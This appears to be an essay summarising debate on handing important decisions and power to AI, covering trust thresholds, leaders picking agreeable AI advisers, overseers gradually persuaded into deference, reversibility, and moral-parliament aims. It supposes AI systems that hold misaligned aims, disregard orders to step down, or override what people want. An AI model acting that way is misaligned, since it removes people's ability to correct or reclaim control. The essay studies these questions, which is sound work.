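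How trustworthy an AI has to be depends on what people compare it with. Suppose an AI with good aims gets an important question right 90% of the time, and one with bad aims always gets it wrong. If a hurried leader would be right 30% of the time, handing the question to the AI improves the odds if the chance that it has good aims is more than one in three. If a well-run reflection would be right 80% of the time, that chance has to be above about 89%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because an AI with bad aims could do far more harm than a leader's ordinary mistake.

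*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies the same choice more formally and finds that misaligned values limit how much a person should delegate, even to a more capable agent. But a capable agent can reach opportunities that the person can't, which sometimes makes up for the difference in values. The model treats both the person and the agent as perfectly consistent maximisers of expected utility, which present AI systems are not.

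Dai replied to the comparison with actual leaders that different people may get very different answers from AI. He asked whether anyone knew what Musk was hearing about philosophy from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, or would hear in future. The claim about Claude compares one AI with several people, but each leader may choose or even own the AI that advises him. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their worldview. If leaders choose AI in the same way, a leader who hands over to his own system may only get more capable help in pursuing the opinions he already holds.

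People may also hand control to AIs without deciding to. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an army of superintelligent systems that obeys a human oversight committee. The systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever it objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it came to agree. A commenter adds that a president who makes every decision himself, but relies on an AI's briefings, may have handed over control without appearing to. So keeping people formally in charge preserves human judgment only if they can still disagree with their advisers for good reasons.

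### Taking power back

Bentham's Bulldog thinks an early handover to AI should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. In a Forethought podcast, he and Moorhouse also discussed an irreversible handover, in which we would "tie ourselves to the mast". This would prevent people from overruling good but unwelcome decisions, but also from correcting bad ones, so it makes sense only if they trust AI's future judgment much more than their own. Bentham's Bulldog adds that leaving power with people is risky too, since they have often locked in harmful institutions for a very long time.

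A legal process for ordering an AI to step down protects people from an AI that is honest but mistaken, because such an AI would obey. A disobedient AI could ignore the order. People would also have to notice that something had gone wrong before they could use the process.

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems given power might return it themselves. They could decide that the handover had been a mistake by people's own standards, or that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. Their goals would be limited, such as ending the immediate danger and protecting people's deliberation from superhuman persuaders, and they would leave questions such as how to settle space for later. They might also slow technology down, since they could be better than people at negotiating agreements. Such a handover would give people some of the time that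 Dai hopes to gain from a pause, but they would need AI they could trust first.

The same post recommends keeping human institutions in place so that they can take over again. A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose their skills. Someone who only reviews an AI's proposals no longer practises producing options or making decisions under pressure, and her reviews may sound competent long after she has lost these abilities. The better the AI performs, the more wasteful it will seem to keep people in practice. Regular exercises in which officials decide without AI might help, though the commenter thought the question of how to maintain these skills was still open.

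### What the AI should aim for

People who hand the reflecting over to AI also have to tell it what to aim for. It could aim for what is objectively good, or for what people would want on reflection. In the Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog leans towards the first but expects the two to coincide in the end, because he thinks people's idealised selves would care about whatever is really worth caring about. He would therefore tell AI to follow the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values.

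If seeking the moral truth and following human reflection always lead to the same result, it doesn't matter which aim people choose for AI. But they could lead to different results if AI makes a mistake. An AI that wrongly believed it had found the moral truth could override what nearly everyone would want after careful thought, while an AI that followed human reflection might preserve an error that all people share. Bentham's Bulldog would ask a philosophically skilled AI whether moral truths exist. The whole plan would then depend on the AI's answer to one of the oldest disputes in philosophy, and people would have little way of checking that answer. A reader also wondered whether an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that contradicted them.

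The compromise also requires further decisions. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after reflection, 50% of people are totalists, 30% hold a person-affecting view (on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people), and 20% hold a critical-level view. AI would then decide as a parliament with those proportions would. Suppose the decision is about the earlier plan to create a billion digital minds, which was worth 400 million units on the totalist view and −600 million on the critical-level view. On the person-affecting view, only the cost to existing people counts, so the plan is worth −100 million.

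If the members vote, they tie 50 to 50. If the AI multiplies each value by the view's share of the seats and adds up the results, the plan comes out 50 million units ahead. But that calculation assumes that a unit means the same on all three views, and their supporters may not accept this. If the members can bargain, the totalists might offer to create only minds with welfare above the critical level, which would satisfy the critical-level members. They might perhaps also offer to compensate existing people for their losses. People would have to choose among these rules before handing over to the AI, or leave that choice to it as well.
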